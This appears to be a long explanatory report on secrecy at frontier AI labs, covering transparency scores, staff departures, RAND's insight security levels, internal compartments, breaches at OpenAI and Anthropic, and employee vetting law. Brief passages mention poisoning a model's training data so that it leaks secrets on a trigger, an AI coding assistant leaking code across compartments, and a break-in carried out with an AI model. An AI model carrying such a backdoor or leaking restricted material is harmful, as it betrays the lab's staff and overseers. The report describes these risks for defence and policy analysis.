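The best long-running measurement is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile. They give companies one point for each of 100 yes-or-no indicators they meet, covering how a company built its main model, what the model can do and how people use it. GPT-4 got zero on the indicator for training data size, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024) quotes the technical report's refusal to disclose it as the reason. Google got a point for naming its web crawler and explaining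 how sites can opt out, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*.

| Edition | Companies scored | Average | Highest | Source of the information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | What companies had already published |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Reports that the companies wrote for the index |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40.69 | 95 | Company reports for seven, the researchers' own searches for six |

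The average score rose by 21 points and then fell by 17, but neither change reliably measures openness. Much of the rise came from companies making new information public, on 16.6 indicators on average, after the researchers first asked them to submit reports in 2024. For the 2025 edition, the researchers rewrote the indicators and made several harder to satisfy, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026), which reported the fall, also warned readers that the criteria had changed.

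*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) also assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI for the first time, and all four scored poorly. Without them, the 2025 average would be about 49, so adding them accounts for roughly half of the fall.

Between 2024 and 2025 Amazon's score fell by 2 points, Anthropic's by 5 and Google's by 6, which tougher indicators alone might explain. OpenAI's fell by 14, Meta's by 29 and that of Mistral, a French developer, by 37. Mistral did not submit a report in 2025, which probably lowered its score. OpenAI and Meta did submit reports, so non-participation can't explain their lower scores. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025.

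Some other evidence doesn't depend on the scoring. In 2024 the Israeli company AI21 Labs disclosed the computation and energy used to train its model and the carbon emitted, but in 2025 it did not. Wan and colleagues found that companies were most secretive about training data, training compute, how people use the finished models, and the effects of that use. Most companies publish evaluations, but often without enough detail for outsiders to repeat them.

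The index covers what companies disclose about their main models, so a paper that DeepMind delays for six months may not affect Google's score. A count of papers by lab and subject, before and after the rules changed, would be a better test of DeepMind's policy. The index does cover the kind of information that OpenAI withheld in 2023, and the large labs still disclose little of it.

### Researchers leaving DeepMind

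Strict rules might drive away researchers who want to publish. Zeki Data, a British firm that tracks technical staff, found that DeepMind hired about 12 researchers and advanced engineers for every one who left in the second quarter of 2023, but about two in the third quarter of 2026. DeepMind made 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, but 18.6% by 2025–26. Zeki followed 20,900 people at ten companies through public information, which may miss some staff. Its founder, Tom Hurd, told Nolan that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules.

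Zeki's researchers said only that the rules may have weakened one of DeepMind's attractions, but several scientists told the Financial Times that limits on publishing were a direct reason for leaving. One called the limits a "career killer" for a researcher, ITdaily reported. Carlini (2025) explained in *Career Update* in March why he was moving from DeepMind to Anthropic after seven years. He wrote that he had joined Google Brain because it was the best place for research in an open environment, and that the most important change since then was its merger into DeepMind.

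But there are several other explanations, and some fit the numbers better. Five current and former employees told Nolan about large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft, frustration over Google's place in the race, low morale, and the appeal of getting shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before they go public. Fortune (2026) also described a reorganisation that employees said was shifting power from DeepMind to Google's headquarters in California. *Why I left Google DeepMind* describes a former employee's campaign, unrelated to publishing, against Google's contracts with immigration authorities and the Pentagon.

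The researchers' destinations also count against publication as the main reason they left. Of those who left in the past year, 25% joined Anthropic, 21% Meta and 14% OpenAI. None of the three is known for publishing the design of its best models, so a researcher who mainly wanted to publish such work would gain little by moving there. Safety researchers could be an exception, since a lab may publish their work freely while hiding its models' architecture.

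DeepMind also lost people in fields less affected by the embargo, which mainly concerns generative AI. The paper on AlphaFold2, its system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had 29 named authors, 13 of whom have since left. DeepMind had moved most of the 29 to other projects, many of them on Gemini, and those reassignments may have contributed more to the departures than the embargo did. Specialists in language models and related systems made up 19.2% of leavers and 15.6% of new arrivals. This difference is consistent with the embargo driving people out, but also with rivals paying more for the scarcest skills.

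Separating these causes would require comparing researchers whose papers DeepMind blocked or delayed with similar colleagues whose papers it didn't, to see whether the first group left sooner. Zeki's figures don't allow this comparison, so they support at most the claim that publication rules were one cause among several, and probably not the largest.

Even a small effect could hurt DeepMind, though, because a researcher who resigns over an embargo may take the withheld knowledge to a rival. In June 2026, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the Transformer paper and helped lead Gemini, left Google for OpenAI. Trade-secret law forbids him to share Google's confidential information, but he can still use his skill at OpenAI.

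### What the labs still publish

The labs still publish papers on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend, and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. In September 2026 DeepMind set up an institute for essays on how society should prepare for more general AI. One of the first essays was about spotting warning signs in a model's reasoning. Outside researchers also contribute, and each article carries a note that its views aren't Google's policy, according to *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind*.

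DeepMind also released an atlas of the human genome that month. It contains predictions of the molecular effects of 9 billion possible single-letter changes to human DNA and is free for non-commercial use, according to Qubit's *Az emberi genom AI-atlaszával rukkolt elő a Google DeepMind* (2026). When the embargo became known, Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian startup Iris.ai, told The Next Web that it was hard to imagine DeepMind releasing something as important as AlphaFold so readily under the new rules. The atlas suggests that she was too pessimistic about biology, at least when the work doesn't reveal how to improve Gemini.

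OpenAI's mathematics results follow a similar pattern. On October 6, 2026, the company published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs might contain errors. The release advertises what the model can do and gives mathematicians results they can use and check, but it doesn't show them how OpenAI trained the model.

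System cards, documents in which a lab describes a model's abilities, risks and safeguards, are a more important exception because they cover the labs' own products. OpenAI published one with GPT-4. But the labs decide how detailed a card is and when it comes out. Google promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' abilities and limits, but Fortune (2025) reported the following April that Gemini 2.5 Pro had no card. A longer safety report appeared in late June, months after the model's full release, and British lawmakers later accused the company of a breach of trust. OpenAI said it published no safety report for GPT-4.1 because it was not a frontier model. Laws in some places now require labs to publish such documents, which takes part of the decision away from them.

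The strongest evidence against a general retreat is that some developers still publish their models' weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that on September 1, 2026, the four highest-scoring models on a widely used index by the firm Artificial Analysis were closed and the next four were open. DeepSeek and Alibaba in China and Mistral in France publish weights. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and training code.

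The Swiss release is unusual. Mozilla examined 16 notable open models and found that none disclosed its training data as fully as the standard definition of open-source AI requires. In the Stanford index, IBM and AI21 Labs averaged 81 points for their open models, while Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged 30. Competitors cannot learn how to make the next model from open weights, so even companies that give away their models keep much of what they know secret.

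### What a lead of about four months is worth

Open models also limit what secrecy can achieve. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimates that the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months on average. Mozilla used a different method and got 4.4 months. Mozilla has long campaigned for open technology and so has an interest in a small number, but its estimate is close to Epoch's.

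Mozilla used METR's time horizons, the length of task (in hours of skilled human work) that a model completes half the time. It found that the horizon of closed models doubles about every 5.5 months. A lag of 4.4 months therefore means that closed models can handle tasks longer by a factor of

2^(4.4 / 5.5) = 2^0.8 ≈ 1.74.

If the best closed model can manage tasks of about 12 hours, its open counterpart can manage tasks of about seven. Open models were also improving faster, with the length of tasks they could manage doubling every 3.9 months. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months, but such trends are based on few models and may easily not hold.

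Secrecy may explain only part of a four-month lead. Even if the labs published every method on the day they released a model, rivals would still need time to gather data, buy computing power and train their own. If that took two months, secrecy would be responsible for only the other two. Rivals may also catch up partly by distillation, which publication rules don't prevent. The labs' real lead may be longer than estimated, though, because the estimates compare models that people outside the labs can test, and labs may have stronger ones in internal use.

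A few months' lead can still be very valuable to a company that sells the best model on the market, particularly if it keeps finding new techniques to replace those that rivals have matched. It would then stay ahead even though no single secret lasted long. By the same reasoning, DeepMind may lose very little by publishing after its six-month embargo. By the time a delayed paper appears, open models will on average have matched the performance the technique helped produce, though perhaps by another route.

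The case for keeping a technique secret for years is much weaker, because most of what the labs now hold back would lose its commercial value much sooner. Secrecy about a dangerous ability, such as breaking into computer networks, can instead give defenders time to repair the flaws that a new model can find, and a few months may be enough. A lab therefore has reason to delay publication and warn the defenders in the meantime.

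## Need-to-know compartments inside the labs

A lab that stops publishing a technique still has to decide which employees may know it. For years the labs let nearly all employees know, because AI research grew out of universities, where people talk about their work. The alternative is to split the staff into groups that each know only a part, as intelligence agencies and weapons programmes do.

### How a compartment works

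A compartment is a project or body of information open only to people its owner has individually admitted. Someone decides what belongs in it and labels the documents, code and data. The owner draws up a list of those admitted, who often sign a separate nondisclosure agreement and may discuss the work only with each other, usually in certain rooms and chat channels. Computer systems block everyone else from opening the files and log any attempts. Many compartments also have a codeword that gives no hint of the contents.

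The rule behind all this is need-to-know, which is different from trust. A senior researcher can be completely reliable and still stay off the list, because every extra person adds some risk. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a chance p of leaking it in a given year, and that these chances are independent. The chance that at least one of n people leaks it is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each person who knows a secret has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking it within a year, a secret that 1,000 employees know has about a 63% chance of getting out in that time. If 50 people know it, the chance is about 5%. Better vetting that halved each person's chance of leaking would still leave the larger group at 39%. The numbers are invented, and a spy who can choose whom to approach will do better than chance, but the example shows why security officers care so much about how many people know a secret.

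### OpenAI's tents and what other labs disclose

OpenAI calls its compartments tents. The Financial Times described them in July 2025, and other outlets retold its report. According to City AM, only employees formally "read in" to a project may see or discuss it, and this restriction applies to senior staff too. American intelligence officers also use "read in" for admitting someone to a secret programme. OpenAI also works on sensitive projects in isolated, offline environments. City AM gives the example of o1, the company's first reasoning model, codenamed Strawberry.

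OpenAI also limited where staff could discuss sensitive work, according to Wilkins in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*. Doors opened by fingerprint, and the company's computers could not reach the wider internet unless someone approved the connection. This "deny-by-default" system makes it harder for a spy's program inside the network to send anything out, because it blocks every unapproved address, while an ordinary filter blocks only those known to be dangerous.

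OpenAI said that Chinese rivals had targeted it, but Wilkins suspected that Meta might be part of the reason for its secrecy. Meta was reportedly offering OpenAI staff signing bonuses of up to nine figures. Tents help in both cases, since researchers who leave can take only what they know. They don't protect against distillation, which requires only the answers that OpenAI sells to customers.

Other labs have disclosed much less. Anthropic's ban on sharing model architectures with METR shows that it sorts information by sensitivity, but the ban covers outsiders and doesn't show which employees may see what. In late October 2026 Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity startup, said it had hacked into Anthropic and reached Slack channels where employees discussed sensitive model details, according to a Reuters article carried by NDTV. Anthropic said the data accessed included some business contact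 details and basic account records.

The best evidence about Google comes from a theft case. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted a former employee of stealing thousands of pages of confidential information about the company's AI technology on behalf of China. Police had arrested him in March 2024, so the case shows how much one employee could collect before then. Google may have tightened its rules since. Meta and xAI do not appear to have publicly described any internal compartments.

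### Why a technique leaks more easily than weights

The most detailed account of how a lab could compartmentalise its research is *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), from the nonprofit research organisation RAND. It extends an earlier RAND framework for protecting model weights. It draws on 20 experts, ten who attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025 and ten who contributed separately. It also draws on 45-minute interviews with eight experts and a literature search for past cases of theft.

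The experts judged whether attackers of various strengths could carry out each attack, and whether particular defences would stop it. The team turned the pooled answers into five-point scores and compared the attackers' scores with the defences'. It considered a proposed security level too weak if the attackers scored much higher, and too strong if the defences did. The published report has no table of these scores, so readers can't see how closely the experts agreed on any single attack.

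Four of the experts were security engineers, four were security leaders, and three specialised in attacks that work through people, such as recruiting an employee. RAND counted only one under AI research. The panel was therefore better placed to judge how secrets leak than how much a compartment would slow down a research team.

A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers and forbid copies on laptops, but it can't confine algorithmic insights this way because they sit in code, design documents, chat messages and people's heads. Workshop participants pointed out that an idea like the Transformer's attention mechanism could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. In 2014, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from high-speed video of objects, such as a bag of chips, that vibrated with the sound. This method would be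 impractical for stealing a weight file, but it might be enough to steal a training trick.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues identified four properties that affect how hard an insight is to protect: how complex it is, how many employees need it, where the lab records it, and whether outsiders can infer it from the product. They saw no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect, so a lab can't simply guard a few large, obvious insights.

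The two kinds of theft also pay off differently. Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once. A stolen insight can improve every model the thief trains afterwards, but only if the thief has the computing power and engineers to use it. From 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given performance about every eight months. A full year of such improvements is therefore worth a factor of

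2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

in computing power. For a country that is short of advanced chips, that is a good reason to steal ideas.

RAND's catalogue has 44 ways to steal an insight, in nine categories that run from unpatched software to an armed break-in. The earlier work on weights supplied 38 of them. Of the six new ones, five depend on what people say, display or remember:

- drawing a researcher out in a friendly conversation
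- getting information from former employees
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- watching or listening from outside the building
- hiding a camera or microphone inside it

The sixth is to poison a model's training data so that the model leaks secrets in response to a particular trigger. The experts worried most about attacks through people. They thought even amateurs could exploit careless mistakes such as exposed passwords and misconfigured systems.

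An AI coding assistant that can read a company's whole codebase may breach a compartment by suggesting lines from a repository that its user isn't allowed to open. So the lab has to apply the compartment's access list to its software as well as its staff.

### RAND's five levels

RAND's insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, each describe the defences a lab would probably need against an attacker of a given strength. Each level includes the measures of those below it.

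| Level | Attacker it should stop | Labels | Compartments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISL1 | An amateur with a few days and up to $1,000 | None | None |
| ISL2 | A professional with several weeks and up to $10,000 | None required | Informal: managers share sensitive research only with teams that need it |
| ISL3 | Ten professionals with several months and up to $1 million, or an insider | Formal sensitivity labels, with matching tags on files | Codewords, lists of names, separate nondisclosure agreements, access that the computer systems enforce, monitoring of transfers |
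| ISL4 | 100 specialists with a year and up to $10 million | Tags that follow copied material; a unique mark for each user or team | Separate encryption keys, two-person access to the most sensitive insights, few or no shared systems |
| ISL5 | 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion | As at ISL4 | Separate facilities and suppliers; nobody works in two top compartments at once |

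RAND illustrates the levels with an invented company. One team has found a training recipe that saves a lot of computing power. Dr. Chen, on another team, needs to know how the recipe's efficiency depends on the training data. With no security, a colleague pastes the whole recipe into a Slack channel that dozens of people can read. At ISL1, Dr. Chen looks it up herself in the other team's files, and a thief with any employee's stolen login could do the same.

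At ISL2, when Dr. Chen needs information from another team, her manager asks that team's leader, who sends a summary of the relevant part. At ISL3, a researcher inside the compartment writes a version that omits the techniques and sends it through a logged channel, and the first such transfer sets off an alert. At ISL4, two people must approve the request, and any document in which Dr. Chen uses the summary inherits its restrictions. At ISL5, she doesn't know who works in the other compartment. Two researchers prepare the summary, a security officer checks it, and staff carry it across on a removable drive under a two-person rule.

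Dr. Chen gets roughly the same summary at every level from ISL2 up. The higher levels protect the recipe from stronger attackers, but each question takes longer to answer, and research tends to raise follow-up questions.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues thought many labs probably already had the measures of the two lowest levels. Defence contractors and other regulated companies already use measures like those at ISL3, so a lab could probably reach that level and still look like an ordinary company. ISL4 requires rooms shielded against radio signals and tight restrictions on staff. At ISL5, the buildings must meet the standard American intelligence agencies set for their most secret rooms, and only people cleared under a single national system, or vetted in an equivalent way, may see certain insights.

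A lab can copy the methods of classified work on its own up to about ISL3. Beyond that, it would probably need a partnership with the national security agencies, because some facilities take years to build and accredit and a company can't grant its own employees security clearances. That partnership would start to involve the state in the lab's secrecy.

The experts agreed that insights need compartments and that insiders are among the main risks. They disagreed about shielded and soundproofed rooms, which people with intelligence backgrounds mostly considered essential and some cybersecurity specialists considered poor value. They also argued over whether a lab's insights are valuable enough to justify measures that would hurt productivity. Those who wanted strong security mostly admitted that it was expensive, and those who stressed the expense mostly admitted that the threat was real.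 RAND left the labs to decide whether the disruption is justified and took no position on which insights deserve protection.

### Shared code at OpenAI

The reports on tenting suggest that OpenAI had reached something like ISL3 for its most sensitive projects by 2025, and its offline environments belong at ISL4. The rest of the company was apparently much more open. In November 2026 Reuters, citing five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, reported that anyone with access to its code could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their work. OpenAI kept most of its code in a single shared repository, or monorepo. It had also kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a code-hosting service, and on Slack.

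The store's size and tangled structure may once have deterred some attackers, but AI agents can now search it quickly. According to the security firm Hacktron AI, three of its researchers used an Anthropic model in July 2026 to break into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts, and from there reached internal systems that included the monorepo. Reports of the tents had appeared a year earlier.

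Some employees had complained to OpenAI's leaders and board about security since before ChatGPT came out in late 2022, and some of them concluded that management cared more about keeping pace with competitors. In 2023 an outsider hacked into the company and took details about GPT-4. OpenAI said that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company, which means that staff had discussed GPT-4 in those channels. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then a researcher there, wrote a memo that year titled "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

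OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls. It said its monorepo does not hold all of its code, the critical details of its models or their weights. It also said that it had restricted access to sensitive work and now reviews its internal tools regularly, which three people had told Reuters it did not do in the past.

These accounts are compatible, because a company can put strict compartments around a few projects and leave everything else open. The disagreement is then about how much sensitive material is outside those compartments, which an outsider can't check. RAND's reasoning supports the employees on one point, since valuable insights can be small. Keeping the main recipe in a separate repository doesn't help much if a few lines in the shared code reveal the key idea.

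OpenAI has been tightening its controls. In August 2026 an executive, Thibault Sottiaux, moved a quarter of its production engineers to security infrastructure, according to one of Reuters' sources. That month OpenAI also described using AI models to find excessive permissions in its systems, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* (2026). In November it announced a security sprint with Cathedral Systems, the startup that said it had hacked Anthropic, and raised its reward for exceptional findings to as much as $172,000. Mediafax's *OpenAI, avertizată ani la rând de propriii angajați* (2026) reproduces the announcement.

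### The firing of Korbak, Balesni and Wang

OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, on October 1, 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*. On September 1, The Information, a technology news site, had claimed that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its reasoning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the reporting "confused". Within weeks the company opened an investigation into the leak.

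Security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones, The Wall Street Journal reported. The staff were looking for messages to Ryan Greenblatt, then at Redwood Research, whom they suspected of passing on the leak. Some had set their chats with him on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called all three to separate meetings at the same time and fired them.

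In an October 9 note quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI's research leaders wrote that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that the breach of trust went beyond what the researchers had described in public. They also wrote that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns and that the company would continue to forgive mistakes made in good faith. OpenAI told the Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal but that this was not the only reason for the firings. It later cited a "pattern of misconduct" without giving details, according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

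All three researchers deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside the company, and Greenblatt denies being the source of the leak. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR, and that it put nothing in writing.

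Balesni had drafted a proposal that labs should agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said that OpenAI had authorised him to speak with Greenblatt and that he had removed company secrets before sharing the proposal. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) quotes him as believing that the company fired the researchers for putting safety before its near-term interests. The Hans India quoted him suggesting a milder explanation, that the firings might have come from a badly run investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep.

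OpenAI told Wang it was firing her for repeatedly opening an executive's email. She said she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, but it had not done so. She also said she had opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI told the Journal it had no problem with the access itself. If her account is right, her case is partly a failure of compartments, because a lab at ISL3 reviews its access lists regularly and would have removed her.

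The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. A lab has a fair reason to forbid disappearing messages for work, because they make it impossible to check what someone shared. From ISL2 upward, RAND's framework bars staff from sending sensitive insights over uncontrolled messaging apps. But Korbak called disappearing messages a basic security practice in Silicon Valley, and OpenAI has not said which secret any of the three disclosed. OpenAI could support its account without revealing the design by giving the evidence to an outside assessor in confidence.

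Earlier, in April 2024, OpenAI had fired Aschenbrenner and another researcher, Pavel Izmailov, over alleged leaks, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Aschenbrenner said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. All five people in the two episodes had worked on safety. That would fit the company punishing critics, but it could also be because safety researchers exchange ideas with outsiders more than most staff do, sometimes as part of the job, and so are more likely to cross a boundary or appear to.

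### What compartments cost

Tenting frustrated some teams at OpenAI and slowed collaboration, City AM reported. Nobody seems to have measured by how much, but rough arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose compartments slow a lab's research by a tenth. Over a year that costs 1.2 months of progress. Suppose also that the lab leads its rivals by four months, roughly the estimated gap between closed and open models, and that one serious leak would wipe out the whole lead. The compartments then pay for themselves only if they lower the yearly chance of such a leak by

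1.2 / 4 = 30 percentage points.

That is a lot to expect from access restrictions. The calculation helps explain why Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". But it counts only the effects on the company. If the thief is a hostile state, much of the harm falls on other people. A lab that weighs only its own costs will therefore build weaker compartments than its government would like. It is also more likely to restrict access to a few projects than to everything, which roughly matches the reports about OpenAI.

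The harm to internal criticism is harder to quantify. A compartment reduces the number of people who can notice that a design is dangerous and limits what they may tell colleagues outside it. Criticism was still possible at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Balesni posted a link to Greenblatt's proposal against opaque designs in a Slack channel with two dozen staff, including the chief scientist, and raised the question with a board member. OpenAI's research leaders said that such debates happen every day.

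Korbak told The Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but the fear is plausible whatever the truth about the firings. Employees know that the company fired people whose work involved outsiders, but they don't know exactly what those people did wrong, so they will probably avoid some conversations that are allowed. OpenAI could reduce this fear without revealing any secrets by publishing clear rules on what staff may tell assessors and through which channels, as Korbak has asked.

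### Labels, appeals and audits in the classified world

Like tents, classified compartments use codewords, lists of names and closed rooms. The main difference is who controls them. Under the executive order on classification, only a few senior officials, such as the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence, may create a special access program, the order's name for its strictest compartments. Unless a statute requires the program, they must find that the threat to the information is exceptional and that ordinary safeguards are not enough. The agency head must also review each program every year.

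OpenAI has not publicly said who may open a tent or when one closes. The formal labels RAND recommends at ISL3 also differ from government classification because they reflect competitive harm as well as security risks. A lab that followed RAND's advice closely would often mark information that the government could not lawfully classify on the same grounds.

RAND's framework gives lab employees no equivalent of a government official's right to challenge a classification label and appeal. It does give them a protected way to report security concerns, but that mainly helps employees who think the lab is too careless, not those who think it is too secretive. Korbak, Balesni and Wang appealed through a public letter to OpenAI's board and safety committees, the only way open to them. OpenAI replied that it did not believe a back and forth would be productive. A federal employee who loses a clearance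 generally gets a written explanation, as far as secrecy allows, and a chance to appeal.

The Information Security Oversight Office, the government's auditor of classification, has a right of access to special access programs and can question whether officials had good reason to classify something. RAND recommends independent tests of each compartment from ISL4, but the lab would commission them, and the testers would look for ways to break in. OpenAI has now had that kind of test from Hacktron, which reported its break-in to the company, and has invited Cathedral to carry out another. Neither firm's job is to assess whether the protected material deserves protection. The embedded assessors come closer to that role. Under the terms that thezvi quotes, Apollo Research can explain in public how OpenAI's redactions affect its conclusions, but it cannot make the company lift them.

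## Screening and monitoring employees

Compartments limit the number of people who know a secret, but a lab still has to decide whom to trust with it. The US government does this with security clearances. Labs can copy some parts of the clearance process, but employment law restricts others.

### How the government decides on a clearance

A person can apply for a US security clearance only if a federal agency or cleared contractor needs them for classified work. Applicants must also be US citizens, with narrow exceptions. They fill in a long questionnaire, known for decades as Standard Form 86, and lying on it is a crime. The form covers roughly ten years of addresses and jobs, as well as relatives abroad, foreign travel, debts, drug use and arrests.

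Investigators, most of whom work for the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, check the candidate's answers against police, court and credit records. For a Top Secret clearance, they usually also interview the candidate and people who know them, such as neighbours and colleagues. Some intelligence agencies add a polygraph test.

An official called an adjudicator then decides, using 13 guidelines from a 2017 directive known as SEAD-4. The guidelines cover matters such as foreign influence, foreign preference, money problems and handling of protected information. Each one lists facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, a brother in Shanghai may count against a candidate, but less so if the two rarely speak. The adjudicator weighs the whole record, and any remaining doubt counts against the candidate. When officials decide whether to classify a document, however,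 doubt counts against classifying it.

The government used to reinvestigate people with Top Secret clearances about every five years and those with Secret clearances about every ten. It now relies on continuous vetting, in which computers regularly check criminal, financial and other records and alert officials to changes. Cleared people must also report certain foreign contacts and trips.

A person who has lost a clearance can see much of the evidence and reply to it with a lawyer's help before an appeal reaches a panel. A contractor's employee can ask for a hearing before an administrative judge. But in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), the Supreme Court held that nobody has a right to a clearance, and courts generally won't review the merits of the decision. The process therefore protects people against careless mistakes more than against an agency determined to deny them a clearance.

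### What the labs are known to do

The labs' hiring is much better documented than their vetting. OpenAI put Paul Nakasone, a former director of the National Security Agency, on its board in June 2024. Anthropic appointed David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, and Dave Luber, a former NSA cybersecurity director, to its national security advisory council, according to The Straits Times' *Help wanted*. In November 2026, OpenAI was advertising for a senior global security investigator with counterintelligence skills, and Anthropic for an engineer to track sophisticated adversaries. Revelio Labs, which follows hiring trends, said counterintelligence hiring was new at frontier AI firms.

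These appointments and advertisements show that the labs want people who know how spies work, but not what those people are allowed to do to staff. A board member doesn't usually run background checks, and an advertisement gives little information about a team's size or power.

Most reporting on how AI labs vet employees relies on unnamed sources. In June 2024 the Financial Times reported, citing people with knowledge of the changes, that Google and OpenAI had tightened their screening of staff and recruits. The labs don't appear to have published what their checks cover, how often they repeat them, or what happens to an employee who fails one.

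There is also little evidence about counter-espionage training at frontier labs. Catherine Marinis-Yaqub, a former CIA officer at the security firm Control Risks, told The Straits Times that she teaches executives to recognise approaches that look like chance meetings at gyms or coffee shops. She did not say whether any of them work at frontier labs.

Rank also matters more in a company than in government. Kathy Lavinder, who recruits corporate security staff, said that security teams cannot veto what executives do. A lab's security chief usually reports to the people whose behaviour may be the problem. In government, a senior official who hides a foreign contact can lose a clearance, and often the job with it.

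### Legal limits on private vetting

Employment law would restrict a lab that wanted to copy the clearance process. In California, where most frontier labs have their headquarters, the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act applies when an employer hires an outside firm to look into someone's character, reputation or way of life. The employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the person ask for a copy of the report.

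Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these duties can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. He reasoned that a counterintelligence assessment should not be shared with the candidate, according to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*. Sharing it would show a spy what the investigators know, but it would also let an innocent candidate correct a mistake, which is why the government lets people see much of the evidence against them.

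The law puts fewer duties on an employer whose own staff research a person's background, and its notice rules don't apply when the employer already suspects the person of misconduct. It therefore mainly obstructs secret checks on people who have given no cause for suspicion, which are the checks most likely to catch a careful spy before hiring.

Anti-discrimination law is a bigger obstacle. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act forbids employers to discriminate by national origin. Immigration law also forbids most employers to reject citizens, refugees, people with asylum and many permanent residents because of their citizenship status, unless a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. An executive order allows the government to reserve clearances for citizens, but a lab that adopted the same rule on its own initiative would probably be breaking the law.

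A company can also go too far in following export rules. In 2023 the Justice Department sued the rocket company SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum on the mistaken ground that export law required it. The department dropped the case in 2025, before any judge had ruled on the allegation.

The deemed-export rule requires employers to consider nationality, because releasing controlled technology to a foreign person inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country and may need a licence. The rule treats permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum like citizens, so at a lab it mostly affects staff on temporary visas. Much of a lab's work is not controlled technology, but an unreleased model's answers can sometimes be, for example when someone tests whether the model can help to build a weapon.

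### A technology control plan, step by step

Defense contractors, chipmakers and research universities manage this risk with a technology control plan, a written procedure that sets out who may access controlled technology and under what conditions. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces the deemed-export rule, looks for six elements in these plans. At an AI lab, they might work as follows.

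1. **Management commitment.** A senior executive signs the plan, names the person responsible for it and gives that person the authority to refuse access.
2. **Physical security.** The lab confines controlled work to certain rooms and records who enters them.
3. **Information security.** Software blocks anyone who lacks permission and keeps a log. Other industries log who opened a stored file, but a model can produce controlled information that was never in any file, so the lab has to log the questions that staff ask and the answers they get.
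4. **Personnel screening.** The lab establishes each employee's status under the export rules and checks for ties that could lead them to pass technology on.
5. **Training.** Employees learn which information is controlled, which colleagues may not receive it, and whom to ask when they are unsure.
6. **Self-evaluation.** The lab audits itself, corrects what it finds and can report violations to the government voluntarily, using the logs as evidence.

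Even with the plan, a lab must apply for a separate licence for each foreign person and include a résumé, which officials assess for the risk of diversion. The lab must keep that person away from the controlled work until officials decide. Export rules make exceptions for some technology and nationals of partner countries, but no comparable exception covers Chinese nationals. For military technology, which has separate rules, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals.

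The deemed-export rule goes beyond ordinary trade secrecy because it gives the government a say over which employees may learn certain things. But the company writes and runs the control plan, and the government decides only the cases that need a licence. Firms in other industries have worked this way for decades, and their products are not generally regarded as classified.

### Three employees

Khawam and Schnabel, who argue for control plans in Just Security, propose that labs vet employees more closely the more harm their access could do. The three employees described below are hypothetical.

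The first is a Brazilian engineer who maintains the billing system. She needs only status and list screening, in which the lab confirms her immigration status and checks her name against the government's lists of people and organisations under sanctions or export restrictions. Khawam and Schnabel think most employees need nothing more.

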